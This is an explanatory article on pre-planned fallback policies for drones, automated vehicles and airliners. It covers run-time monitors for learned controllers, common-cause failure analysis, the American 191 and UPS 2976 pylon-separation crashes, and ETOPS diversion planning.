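# Pre-planned fallback policies for systems whose failure behaviour is not fully modelled

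## What a pre-planned fallback consists of

A pre-planned fallback is a course of action that designers or operators choose in advance for a system to take when part of it fails or when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. For example, an airliner diverts to another airport, a robotaxi pulls over, or a simple controller takes over from a neural network. Aviation has the most developed fallback practice, which is based on failures that engineers understand well. Nobody can list all the ways a machine-learned controller might fail, so it is an open question how much of aviation's practice applies to such systems.

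*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a delivery drone that navigates a city by camera. A neural network detects obstacles in the images, and the drone steers around them. Such networks can err badly on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike their training data, such as an image of an odd-looking crane or one taken with low sun on a wet lens. Often there is no warning, and the network keeps detecting obstacles as before even though some of its detections are wrong. A drone in that condition should not keep flying between buildings, so it has to land.

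### The parts

"Land" sounds like a single instruction, but someone has to settle several things before take-off if the landing is to go well.

The nominal controller flies the drone in ordinary operation. Here it is the network and the steering that depends on it. It may be learned or unverified, or both. Unverified means nobody has shown by analysis or testing that it meets its safety requirements. The failure model is a list of the ways the drone can fail, how likely each is, and what the drone can still do afterwards. For this flight, one entry is an unreliable obstacle detector, with a note that the drone can still measure its speed and tilt.

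The monitor checks during the flight whether to give up normal operation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes its job for learned components as catching an anomaly or failure early enough to start a mitigation, as a safeguard on top of the checks engineers make before deployment. The condition the monitor looks for is the trigger. For example, the drone might stop relying on the network when a score measuring the camera image's unfamiliarity exceeds a fixed level.

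The trigger starts the fallback actions (slow down, descend, stop the motors). These lead to a safe end state, a condition in which the drone can remain without unacceptable risk, such as standing in an empty field. The margin is the extra battery charge, height, time or distance that the planners require beyond what they calculate to be necessary, because winds and calculations are both unreliable. The fallback policy is the whole rule, fixed in advance, for what the drone does once normal operation ends.

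Run-time assurance uses a monitor and a trusted backup to limit an unverified controller during operation. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress that the mechanism need not depend on what is inside the controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers can therefore change the network without verifying the mechanism again. The article also warns that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the nominal controller but cannot replace that confidence.

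A fallback can let a vehicle keep driving. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle with a monitor that looks for kinds of objects absent from the training data. When the monitor finds one, the vehicle switches from learned perception to a conventional, non-learned path and stores the sensor data for later retraining.

Drone regulators draw several of these parts on a map. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, starts from a flight volume, the space in which the operator plans to fly. Around it lies a contingency volume. Crossing into this volume is a trigger, and the drone must begin its contingency procedures. Beneath and beyond is a ground risk buffer, a margin of ground on which the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume out of control. Slides from the European Union Aviation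 Safety Agency on its method for assessing drone operations arrange the actions in escalating steps. While the operator still has control, the drone returns home, switches to manual control or lands at a site chosen beforehand. After loss of control, it lands as soon as possible or the operator terminates the flight.

The safe set contains every state that breaks no safety limit at this moment. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within the safe set. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it has left the recoverable set. A trigger that waits until the drone breaks a safety limit is therefore nearly always too late. Each fallback has its own recoverable set, which in the car's case grows with better brakes and shrinks on a wet road. The car example comes from Hobbs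 and colleagues, who call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set". Both usages appear in the control literature.

### Each part can fail by itself

A fallback can leave a system in an unsafe place even when its monitor, trigger and manoeuvre all work. Suppose a drone's obstacle detector degrades over a city. The monitor detects the fault at once and triggers the fallback, and the drone descends smoothly into the middle of a busy road.

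Sinha and colleagues simulated this. A simplified drone had to cross a strip of ground on which it must not land, with permitted landing areas on either side, and at some point its vision failed. One version of the controller flew its normal route, looked for a way to land only after the failure, and crash-landed on the forbidden strip. The other version re-planned at every time step (model predictive control, the MPC of the paper's title) and always kept a permitted landing area within reach. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only when it had found a path that would let it land on the far side. The simulation assumed that the second controller had a perfect monitor, so the comparison tests only the reachability of the end state, which it illustrates well.

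The other parts have failures of their own:

| Part that fails | What happens to the drone |
|---|---|
| Failure model | The list has no entry for the fault, so the planners never built a response to it |
| Monitor | The detector degrades unnoticed and the drone flies on; or the monitor raises an alarm over nothing and the drone abandons a good flight |
| Trigger | The alarm level is so high that the last reachable field is already behind the drone |
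| Fallback actions | The descent relies on the camera images that have just become unreliable |
| Margin | A headwind empties the battery short of the field |
| Safe end state | The drone lands in time, on a road |

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines 30 unsuccessful driving runs under randomly generated faults. The fallback started in all 30 but was insufficient each time. The paper attributes most of these failures to the recovery controller, which could not always handle dense traffic or awkwardly placed checkpoints, and finds the monitor generally capable. The count covers only unsuccessful runs, so it does not show how often the fallback succeeds, but it does suggest that a better monitor would have helped little in these runs.

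A fallback can also cause damage that would not otherwise have happened. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system, Auto GCAS, that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that "prevent collisions" came third in its list of requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". There were practical reasons for this order. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. And if the navigation unit that measures the aircraft's attitude is faulty, the manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system is therefore required to block the automatic recovery whenever a subsystem that supports it has failed.

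That last case shows why a table of separate failures is too reassuring. A single event, called a common cause, can disable several parts that the planners had counted as independent. This violates the single-failure assumption, which planners often use, that one thing fails at a time and the rest keeps working as designed. On the drone, a power supply fault might disable both the camera and the speed sensor, removing the nominal controller and the means of landing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, notes that faults in shared sensors, shared models or timing can invalidate both the check on an action and the fallback behind it. It recommends testing the safeguards together as well as individually.

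### Why commit beforehand

There are three main reasons to plan a drone's fallback in advance, even though a plan made on the spot could use more information about the street below.

One reason to plan a fallback in advance is that there is little time to choose one during a failure. The designers of Auto GCAS did not want it to act before an alert pilot would have, so they counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. That is too little time to weigh alternatives. The drone has somewhat longer, but because it is moving, some landing places drop out of range with each second it spends deciding.

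Engineers can also test a fixed manoeuvre many times before anyone depends on it, which they can't do with a plan composed during the emergency. Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons for using so few manoeuvres: engineers can verify each one ahead of time, the on-board computer has less to calculate, and the people in the aircraft find the behaviour easier to understand and trust.

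The remaining reason is that some resources can be set aside only before a failure. An airliner that has to reach another airport after an engine failure needs to have taken off with enough fuel. For Sinha's drone, the reserve is its speed and position. The drone slowed down before the road while its vision was still working. If it had waited for the failure, it could not have reached the far side, however clever its response. The reserve is also an ongoing disadvantage of the fallback, because the drone has to maintain it on every flight, including the great majority on which nothing goes wrong.

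*Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) objects that existing recovery methods depend on faults listed beforehand, on landing targets that do not change, or on fixed behaviours. A field that was empty when the planners chose it may hold a football match when the drone arrives. The paper proposes that a large vision-language model, a network that interprets images and reasons about them in text, should choose a landing place from the scene at the time, and it reports safe landings with acceptable delays. The objection is fair, but the proposal is harder to accept as a replacement for a pre-planned fallback, because it relies on another learned component that works from camera images, and an unfamiliar scene may be what made the obstacle detector fail. It looks more promising for failures that leave vision intact, such as a weak battery, or for choosing among landing places that someone has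 already checked.

### Three degrees of knowledge about failure

A fallback planned in advance relies on assumptions about failures that have not happened yet. In the road-crossing simulation, the guarantee of a safe landing holds only if the drone's tilt and velocity sensors stay accurate after its vision fails and the wind pushes it sideways by no more than about a third of a metre per second. Hobbs and colleagues say that, across their field, safety guarantees derived from a mathematical model are invalid when the real system departs far enough from that model.

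How heavy the price is depends on how much the planners know, and it helps to separate three conditions they may be in.

**Listed failures with known consequences.** The radio link to the drone drops out. Everyone expects this to happen sooner or later, and everyone knows what is left: the drone can still fly, see and navigate, and it cannot receive orders. A fixed rule handles this well. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a summary of the rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed for drones flying beyond their operator's sight, accordingly lists procedures for lost communications among the things operators would have to have. (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported in early December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review.)

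**Listed failures with uncertain consequences.** Sinha and colleagues give the example of an aircraft whose vision system was trained on images of American runways and is then flown in Europe. Planners can foresee that the system may do worse there, but they can't know how much worse, or on which runways, without testing it. They can list the failure and leave its consequences open, then either run trials to learn some of them or choose a margin large enough to cover what they don't know.

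If nobody listed a failure in advance, the plan has no trigger designed for it and no estimate of what will still work afterwards. The planners do not know which assumption will fail.

Aviation rules mostly address listed failures whose consequences are known. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation requires proof that an aircraft stays within strict safety limits under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. This requirement makes sense only for failures that someone has identified, because nobody can assign a probability to an event they have not thought of. It is reasonable for engines, pumps and radios, because engineers have spent decades cataloguing how they wear out and break.

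The rules also address failures that are not on the list. The European drone method, in an older text published by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, counts an operation as out of control if no contingency procedure could handle the situation, or if the outcome "highly relies on providence". For such cases the method limits the harm without specifying the cause. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) bases the starting figure for ground risk on the drone's size and speed and the population density under the flight area and its buffer, regardless of why the drone might come down. The FAA's proposal would require operators to report every unplanned or precautionary landing, which over time adds unlisted failures to the list.

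Learned controllers often fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. When the obstacle detector misreads a scene, nothing in it has broken. Its training did not cover that image, and nobody could list all the images that training leaves out. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in *Connected Dependability Cage*, avoids part of this problem because it can raise an alarm without identifying what is wrong. But the alarm does not show what the system can still do. For their drone, Sinha and colleagues assume that the measurements needed for landing are still good, whatever has happened to the vision.

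## Deciding which failures the fallback must survive

Designers of a transport aircraft have to list the ways it can fail, which nobody can do for a learned obstacle detector. They search systematically, working down from the aircraft's functions and up from its parts, and then work out how likely each outcome is. Even so, 273 people died at Chicago in 1979 after a crew correctly followed the fallback procedure for a slightly different failure from the one they had.

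### How engineers make the list

Functional hazard assessment starts with a list of the aircraft's functions, such as providing thrust or showing the pilots their airspeed. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it, performed it wrongly or performed it at the wrong moment, and they grade the consequence by severity. The grade depends on the phase of flight. For example, reverse thrust is useful after touchdown but can be deadly in a climb. Teresa Konopka, a systems safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, gives the example of lost thrust in AVweb's *Guest Post*. A team grades the loss as catastrophic before assessing how each propulsion system and subsystem could contribute to it.

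Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction, from the component up. Engineers take one component, such as a hydraulic valve, and list the ways it can fail, such as sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. They then trace the effects of each failure on the system that contains the valve, and on the aircraft. The resulting long table is good for finding small parts whose failure has large consequences. It is much less useful for finding dangerous combinations of failures, because each row usually describes one part failing while everything else works. Engineers who plan from the table alone are therefore making the single-failure assumption, perhaps without noticing.

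A fault tree shows how failures can combine to cause one bad event, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure. Engineers put that event at the top, draw the events that could produce it below, and join them with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events under it is enough, so the probabilities of rare events roughly add. An AND gate means that all of them must happen together, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Engineers can then read off the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. If a combination has only one member, that failure is enough to cause the top event by itself.

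The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that accompanies the main rule, describes acceptable means of compliance, but not the only ones.

Designers then have to decide how to handle each entry. They provide a fallback for an engine that stops during take-off, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines and crews can practise doing so. No procedure would help if a wing broke off, so designers provide no fallback and rely on strong construction and regular inspection to prevent it. Both decisions are sensible, but if a failure that designers meant to prevent happens anyway, the crew responds with a fallback written for a different failure.

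### What the rule demands of a transport aircraft

In the United States the main rule is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) put into its present form in August 2024. It concerns failure conditions, meaning the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft. A catastrophic condition is, roughly, one that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Such a condition must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. The European counterpart, CS 25.1309, has the same two requirements. The American rule also restricts latent failures, which neither crew nor mechanics would notice, because a backup that has already failed cannot help when it is needed.

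In the copy that CustomsMobile publishes, the regulation defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The numerical limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour comes from guidance. According to the encyclopedia article *AC 25.1309-1*, that guidance allows a condition in the milder "major" class to be as likely as one in 100,000. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that a given catastrophic condition ever occurs in that fleet is about 9 percent.

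The figure looks more precise than its usual derivation justifies. Regulators estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours and that system failures accounted for a tenth of them, which gives one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They then guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them.

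Designers cannot meet the ban on single failures by calculating that a failure is unlikely, however small the probability. European regulators applied the same idea to flight controls. Their older rule required safe flight and landing after any single failure that designers had not shown to be extremely improbable. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* requires it after any single failure, even an extremely improbable one, except for one class that the rule treats separately. The change makes sense because a probability that small is only as reliable as the list of causes used to calculate it.

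### How independence produces small numbers

No manufacturer can fly enough hours to observe a rate of 10⁻⁹, so the figure has to come from multiplication. Suppose that an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, any one of which can move the controls, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

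10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

This is a thousand times better than the rule demands, and the individual systems are nothing special.

Now suppose that a small share of each system's failures, β, comes from events that disable all three at once. A bursting engine might throw fragments through a spot where the pipes run close together. If *p* is the chance that one system fails in the hour, the chance of losing all three becomes approximately

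P ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

The common cause contributes the term β*p*, which outweighs the other one even when β is tiny:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance of losing all three systems in an hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹² |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁶ |

If one in every 1,000 failures has a common cause that disables all three hydraulic systems, the aircraft misses the target by a factor of 100, even though the other 999 are as independent as the designers believed. A fourth system would not help if the same event disabled it too. To meet the target, no more than about one failure in 100,000 may have a common cause, and hardly anyone could collect enough failures to measure a share that small. Engineers therefore use the layout to argue that the systems are independent. They run the pipes along different routes, draw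 power from different sources and keep the parts far apart.

Such arguments can go out of date. Konopka recalls a new version of an existing aircraft for which the rest of the team was ready to reuse the original distance between two air-data sensors on the fuselage. The original designers had set the sensors far enough apart that one bird could not hit both. Konopka checked which birds aircraft had struck in recent years, found the spacing too small for them, and persuaded a senior engineer to increase it.

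The FAA's 2022 proposal for the current rule covered common causes by defining a "single failure" to include any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the designer. But the designer still has to think of the event that links the failures. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, did not foresee what would happen to its wing if an engine came off.

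### American Airlines Flight 191

Engine failure on take-off is one of the failures that airlines plan for most carefully. If an engine fails after the aircraft has passed a decision speed, V1, the crew continues the take-off on the remaining engines and climbs at a speed called V2, which they look up before departure. V2 gives a safe climb with one engine out and keeps a margin above the stall, the point at which a wing loses much of its lift.

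On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, a three-engined aircraft with 271 people on board, took off from Chicago for Los Angeles in clear weather. Its V2, the minimum safe climb speed after an engine failure, was 153 knots that day. As the nose came up, the left engine broke away, along with the pylon that held it under the wing and about three feet of the wing's leading edge. They passed over the wing and fell onto the runway.

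The damage had begun during maintenance. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had asked airlines to replace bearings in the engine mounts, and had written the instructions assuming that mechanics would remove the engine first and then the pylon. To save time, American's mechanics removed both as one unit with a forklift. A forklift cannot make fine movements, and when they put the unit back, part of the rear mount struck the wing fitting and cracked. The FAA's *American Airlines Flight 191, N110AA*, a review of the accident and its lessons, adds that Continental Airlines had caused nearly identical damage twice in the preceding months. Continental treated both cases as maintenance errors and did not report them to the manufacturer or the FAA.

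The crew thought an engine had failed. They could not know that it had come off the wing and severed four hydraulic lines as it separated. Those lines fed the slats, which are panels that extend from the front edge of the wing so that it can fly more slowly without stalling. Only hydraulic pressure held the slats out on the DC-10. As the fluid drained away, the airflow pushed the outer slats on the left wing back in, and that wing then stalled at a higher speed than the right one.

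The engine had also driven a generator. Its loss cut power to the captain's instruments, the left stall-warning computer, the warning that the slats on the two wings are in different positions, and the only motor that shakes the control column before a stall. A single event had removed thrust, lift on one side, and the warnings that would have alerted the crew to the lost lift.

Flight recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) show how the fallback made matters worse. The aircraft left the ground at 159 knots, 6 knots above V2. Nine seconds later it had reached 172 knots and was climbing steadily with its wings level. But American's procedure after an engine failure was to climb at V2 until 800 feet. The crew held the nose up at 14 degrees, the target displayed for a two-engine climb by the flight director, an instrument that guides pilots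 in pitch. The aircraft slowed by about a knot per second.

Twenty seconds after lift-off, at 325 feet and 159 knots, the left wing stalled. The aircraft rolled left until its wings were past the vertical, although by the end the pilots were applying full opposite aileron and rudder. It hit the ground 31 seconds after lift-off, killing everyone on board and two people on the ground.

The crew recognised the fallback's trigger and performed its action accurately, but the failure model was wrong. V2 rests on the assumption that an engine failure removes that engine's thrust and leaves the rest of the aircraft unaffected, including the wing's ability to produce lift. The left wing's slats had retracted, which raised its stall speed to 6 knots above V2. The crew would probably have done better to keep the speed they already had.

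The procedure was reasonable for an ordinary engine failure, after which V2 is a good speed and slowing towards it trades speed the aircraft does not need for height it may need. The NTSB nevertheless listed "the intolerance of prescribed operational procedures to this unique emergency" among the contributing causes. American's procedure did not address engine failure after the aircraft had passed V2.

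American then rewrote the procedure. If an engine fails between V2 and V2 + 10 knots, the crew holds the current speed. If it fails at a higher speed, the crew keeps at least V2 + 10 and ignores the flight director's guidance to slow to V2. On Flight 191, V2 + 10 would have been 163 knots, 4 knots above the stall speed. Holding the speed at the moment of failure would not have been enough by itself, because the engine came off about a second before lift-off, when the aircraft was probably going no faster than 159 knots.

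The FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate for 37 days, and inspectors found nine more cracked mounts. The agency also ordered changes to the stall-warning system so that the computers on each side received slat positions from both wings. The NTSB went further and asked the FAA, when certifying a design, to consider the multiple failures that can follow from damage to a primary structure that carries essential systems. Until then, structural engineers had designed the pylon to stay on and systems engineers had analysed the hydraulics with the pylons attached, so neither analysis covered a pylon that came off and damaged the hydraulics.

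### UPS Flight 2976

Forty-six years later, on 4 November 2025, the left engine and pylon of a UPS MD-11 freighter, the DC-10's successor, separated just after the nose rose for take-off at Louisville, Kentucky. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet by its radio altimeter. It cleared the fence beyond the runway, hit a warehouse roof with its left landing gear and crashed into the buildings behind. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, the Board's chair, Homendy (2026), said fifteen people died: the three crew and twelve people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

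Investigators know that the engine came off when both lugs in its rear mount broke. The lugs are metal loops bolted side by side, and a spherical bearing inside them connects the pylon to the wing. Both lugs had cracks from metal fatigue. Fatigue had also cracked the bearing's outer ring, called the race, around its whole circumference and split it in two.

Investigators do not yet know why the aircraft gained so little height. The NTSB's performance study has to explain that, and how the loss of the left engine and pylon affected the aircraft's handling. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* gives a ground speed of about 184 knots from when the left engine's data became unreliable until about three seconds before the recording ended. The tail engine's rotor speeds showed small disturbances over the same period. No published evidence shows the crew slowing down towards a prescribed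 speed, as the crew of Flight 191 did, and there is no basis for blaming the procedure.

Funk (2026) reports in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* that UPS has told investigators the crash was inevitable once the pylon had separated. If so, no fallback could have saved the aircraft, and the only defence was to prevent the separation. But UPS has an interest in that conclusion, and the NTSB has not adopted it. The investigation's public page, the NTSB's *UPS Flight 2976 Crash During Takeoff* (2026), lists no final report. In closing remarks at its May hearing, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish by May 2027.

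Much more is known about the years before the crash. Several organisations had evidence that the bearing could fail, but Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, judged that this would not endanger a flight. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) gives the fullest account of the hearing evidence. In 2002 an operator reported a race that had broken in half and a bent lug. In September 2007 mechanics found another broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing concluded in an internal review that a failed bearing would not make the lug joint fail, and that if one lug broke, the other would hold.

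Boeing's argument applies the single-failure assumption to the two lugs, which would be reasonable only if they cracked for unrelated reasons. Both lugs surround the same bearing, and a broken race changes how the load spreads across them, so one fault can damage both. In the notation used above for hydraulic systems, Boeing's argument amounts to setting β to zero for two parts with an obvious common cause of failure. Boeing also had reports of the damage. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the 2007 lug crack never entered the safety process that Boeing and the FAA shared, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had.

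Certification separated the lugs from the bearing in the same way. The lugs, but not the bearing, counted as principal structural elements, which receive stricter analysis because their fatigue failure could be catastrophic. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness at the hearing conceded that a failed bearing does not directly break the lugs, but said that it appears able to weaken them and should be in the stricter class. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 McDonnell Douglas bulletin had described failures of the bearing race as a "safety of flight condition", but Boeing judged in its 2011 service letter that they were not.

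Published counts of the earlier bearing failures differ, mostly because they cover different things. In its 2011 letter, Boeing told airlines of four failures on three aircraft. Investigators later found that ten had occurred before the crash. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA; two of these were reported to both, and one of the ten was reported to neither. Only two reached Boeing's formal safety review, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, which also reports that inconsistent part names and codes made the FAA's records hard to search for trends. Carrier Management (2026) reported FAA officials' testimony that four reports spread over years would not have been enough to reveal a trend. They may be right, but ten reports would have been harder to set aside, and no organisation had all ten.

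Meanwhile the inspection that might have caught the cracks moved further away. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the threshold for the first special inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260, and supported the request with a fatigue calculation from the aircraft's certification. The FAA agreed. Konopka lists five bearing failures between 2002 and 2009, at between 6,058 and 13,650 flights, so every one of them came well before even the original threshold. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights. (Accounts conflict on how many failures came to light after the change. Funk counts three, but Aviation Week has three since June 2020 alone, and Konopka mentions another from 2017.)

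After the crash, UPS found fractured bearing races on three of its 26 other MD-11s. More than a tenth of those aircraft had the fault, so it was not rare. It had been left off the list of dangerous failures because it was believed to have no dangerous consequence. FedEx has since returned its MD-11s to service, and operators must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights.

Design rules still don't seem to settle how to treat the complete separation of a pylon. Godlewski's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* reports that Boeing officials at the hearing said the MD-11's designers had not considered it. FAA witnesses said that current requirements account for a pylon breaking off in certain emergency landings, and mainly address spilled fuel. Boeing's witnesses described protections for the slats if hydraulic pressure fails. So the makers of the MD-11 had dealt with one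 of the consequences that destroyed Flight 191, but still treated the pylon separation that led to it as something to prevent rather than survive.

### Why a learned controller resists such a list

After both crashes, investigators could examine a broken part, find out why it had cracked and look for the same crack in other aircraft. They may have no such part to examine when a neural network steers a drone into a crane.

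Some of the method still applies. Functional hazard assessment does not depend on knowing how a component works, so a team can write down that the obstacle detector might miss an obstacle, report one that is not there or put one in the wrong place, and can grade each error by its consequences. Engineers can also tabulate the ordinary failures of the camera, the computer and the power supply. The difficulty is in identifying the causes of the detector's errors and estimating their probabilities.

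A hydraulic valve has only a handful of failure modes because it can do only a few things. A team tabulating a network's failure modes can enter "low sun on a wet lens", then "low sun on a wet lens with a crane in view", and keep adding rows indefinitely. The team also cannot be sure that the rows correspond to anything in the network, because two scenes that look alike to an engineer may produce quite different outputs.

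Redundancy, aviation's usual remedy, loses most of its value when the spare is an exact copy. Three pumps of the same design wear out at different times because their materials and histories differ slightly. Three copies of a network have identical weights, so they make the same mistake when they receive the same image. In the hydraulic formula β is then 1, and three detectors that each err once in 10,000 images are no better than one. Separate cameras help a little, and separately trained networks may help more, but networks trained on similar collections of images are likely to have similar gaps. The same problem affects the whole fleet. Fatigue usually cracks one aircraft before the others, which gives engineers time to inspect the rest, but a crane that the network cannot recognise endangers every drone that flies past it.

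A dead pump shows no pressure on its gauge, but a detector that has missed a cable produces the same output as one looking at empty air. The network's own confidence score is of limited help, because the network that made the mistake also computed the score.

Even if a monitor catches the error, the system's remaining capability is unknown. An ordinary engine failure leaves a three-engined aircraft with about two-thirds of its thrust, and the aircraft's manuals give the resulting climb performance. But when a detector misreads a crane, nobody knows whether it will read the next roof correctly or whether it read the last ten streets correctly. A designer who assumes that only the crane is affected is making the kind of assumption behind V2, that the damage is limited to the part that triggered the alarm.

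Even a sound measurement of the error rate may not apply elsewhere. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in one image in a million under good light and in one in a hundred with low sun on a wet lens. In a city where those bad conditions make up 0.1 percent of flying time, it misses about 11 obstacles per million images. Where they make up 5 percent, the same network misses about 500, some 45 times as many. Pump failure rates also depend on the surroundings, but engineers know which conditions matter (heat, vibration, dirt) and can test across the range. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter for images. Successive images also can't be counted as separate attempts, because a drone's camera captures nearly the same picture many times as it approaches a crane, and a detector that misses the crane in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

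When a pump gets a new seal, its old service records still apply because most of the pump is unchanged. Retraining can alter weights throughout a network, so a version that has learned to recognise cranes may have become worse at cables, and the team can't rely on the old version's failure rates without fresh tests. The ten bearing reports could have shown a pattern if somebody had put them together, because they all concerned one type of part over twenty years. The operators of a drone whose network changes every month would have to start a new record with each update.

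## Setting fixed margins and choosing alternates in aviation

Engineers understand engine failures well enough for regulators to set much of the fallback policy as fixed numbers. The clearest example is a twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean, where the nearest runway may be more than two hours away on one engine.

The rules for such flights are called ETOPS, which once stood for "extended twin-engine operations" and now means "extended operations". The International Civil Aviation Organization calls them EDTO, short for "extended diversion time operations", and both EASA and the UK CAA have drafted changes to adopt that term.

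The example below is a flight with 2,000 nautical miles (nm) of ocean between two alternates, the airports to which the crew would divert. For simplicity, both lie on the route. With one engine stopped, the aircraft has an airspeed of 400 knots (nm per hour).

### The 60-minute rule

According to the FAA's guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the limit on how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport dates from 1936, when operators of aircraft with two piston engines had to show that there were usable landing fields every 100 miles along the route. In 1953 the limit became 60 minutes' flying time from an adequate airport, for aircraft with two or three engines. Regulators exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964 but kept the limit for twins because engines still failed too often.

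The 60-minute limit is based on flying with one engine stopped, in standard temperatures and no wind. In the example, the aircraft covers 400 nm in that time, so the middle 1,200 nm of the crossing lies outside the limit. A twin-engine aircraft may fly there only with special approval.

The FAA granted the first exceptions in 1977, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It allowed up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, and later permitted 15 percent extensions of both limits, to 138 minutes and, in the North Pacific only, 207. According to the preamble to the current rule (FAA, 2007), twins made fewer than 1,000 ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns fell by more than half over the same period.

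The 2007 rule also applied many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines if they fly more than 180 minutes from an adequate airport. Extra engines do not help much with a fire in the hold or a sick passenger, and they do not prevent a loss of cabin pressure. Of 73 such losses in cruise on one manufacturer's aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 were on aircraft with more than two engines.

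The FAA summarises its approach as "preclude and protect". Precluding a diversion means making it unlikely through reliable design and careful maintenance. For example, a qualified mechanic checks the engines' oil levels and consumption shortly before an ETOPS flight. Protecting a diversion means making sure that an aircraft that does divert has enough fuel and an open airport to land at.

### Choosing the airports

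The UK CAA's *SPA.ETOPS.110 ETOPS en-route alternate aerodrome* requires an adequate alternate airport to be available at the expected time of use and to have air traffic services, sufficient lighting, communications, weather reports, navigation aids, emergency services and at least one instrument approach (a published procedure for descending towards the runway in cloud). EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 21*, the European guidance on ETOPS, adds that the runway must be long enough for the aircraft to stop in the expected wind and surface conditions.

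The planners also need a margin for weather. Each instrument approach has minimum conditions for landing, including a decision height and a visibility along the ground. At the decision height, pilots must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights. For a standard precision approach, which guides the aircraft both sideways and vertically, the UK CAA's *SPA.ETOPS.115 ETOPS en-route alternate aerodrome planning minima* adds 200 feet to the height and 800 metres to the visibility. If pilots could normally land with a decision height of 200 feet and a visibility of 550 metres, planners would need a forecast of at least 400 feet and 1,350 metres. EASA's increments for less precise approaches are 400 feet and 1,500 metres.

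The forecast must stay above these raised minima from the earliest time the aircraft might land until an hour after the latest. The extra height and visibility provide a margin in case the forecast turns out too optimistic.

After departure, the margin no longer applies, and the forecast for each alternate need only meet the ordinary landing minima. The crew check again before the ETOPS entry point, where the route first goes beyond 60 minutes from an adequate airport. If an alternate has closed or its weather has fallen below the minima, they have to find a replacement within the permitted diversion time or change the route. The higher minima required before departure make such changes during the flight less likely.

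### The one-engine speed and the diversion limit

The 400 knots in the example is a speed the airline chooses for planning. EASA allows any one-engine cruise speed within the aircraft's certified limits, subject to the regulator's approval. The airline must then use that speed to draw the area in which it may operate and to calculate fuel. It also uses the speed to calculate the height at which the aircraft would level off after losing an engine, unless it chooses another speed for clearing terrain.

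A higher approved speed allows routes farther from land. At 400 knots, an aircraft with a 180-minute approval may fly up to 1,200 nm from an alternate, and at 420 knots up to 1,260 nm. But flying faster usually burns more fuel and may force the aircraft to level off lower. In a real emergency, the captain may choose a different speed to suit the situation.

The manufacturer obtains approval of a maximum diversion time for the combination of aircraft and engine, and the airline obtains its own approval to use it. Under EASA's guidance, an airline normally needs at least twelve months' experience with the aircraft, or proof that its procedures already work, before it may fly up to 180 minutes from an alternate.

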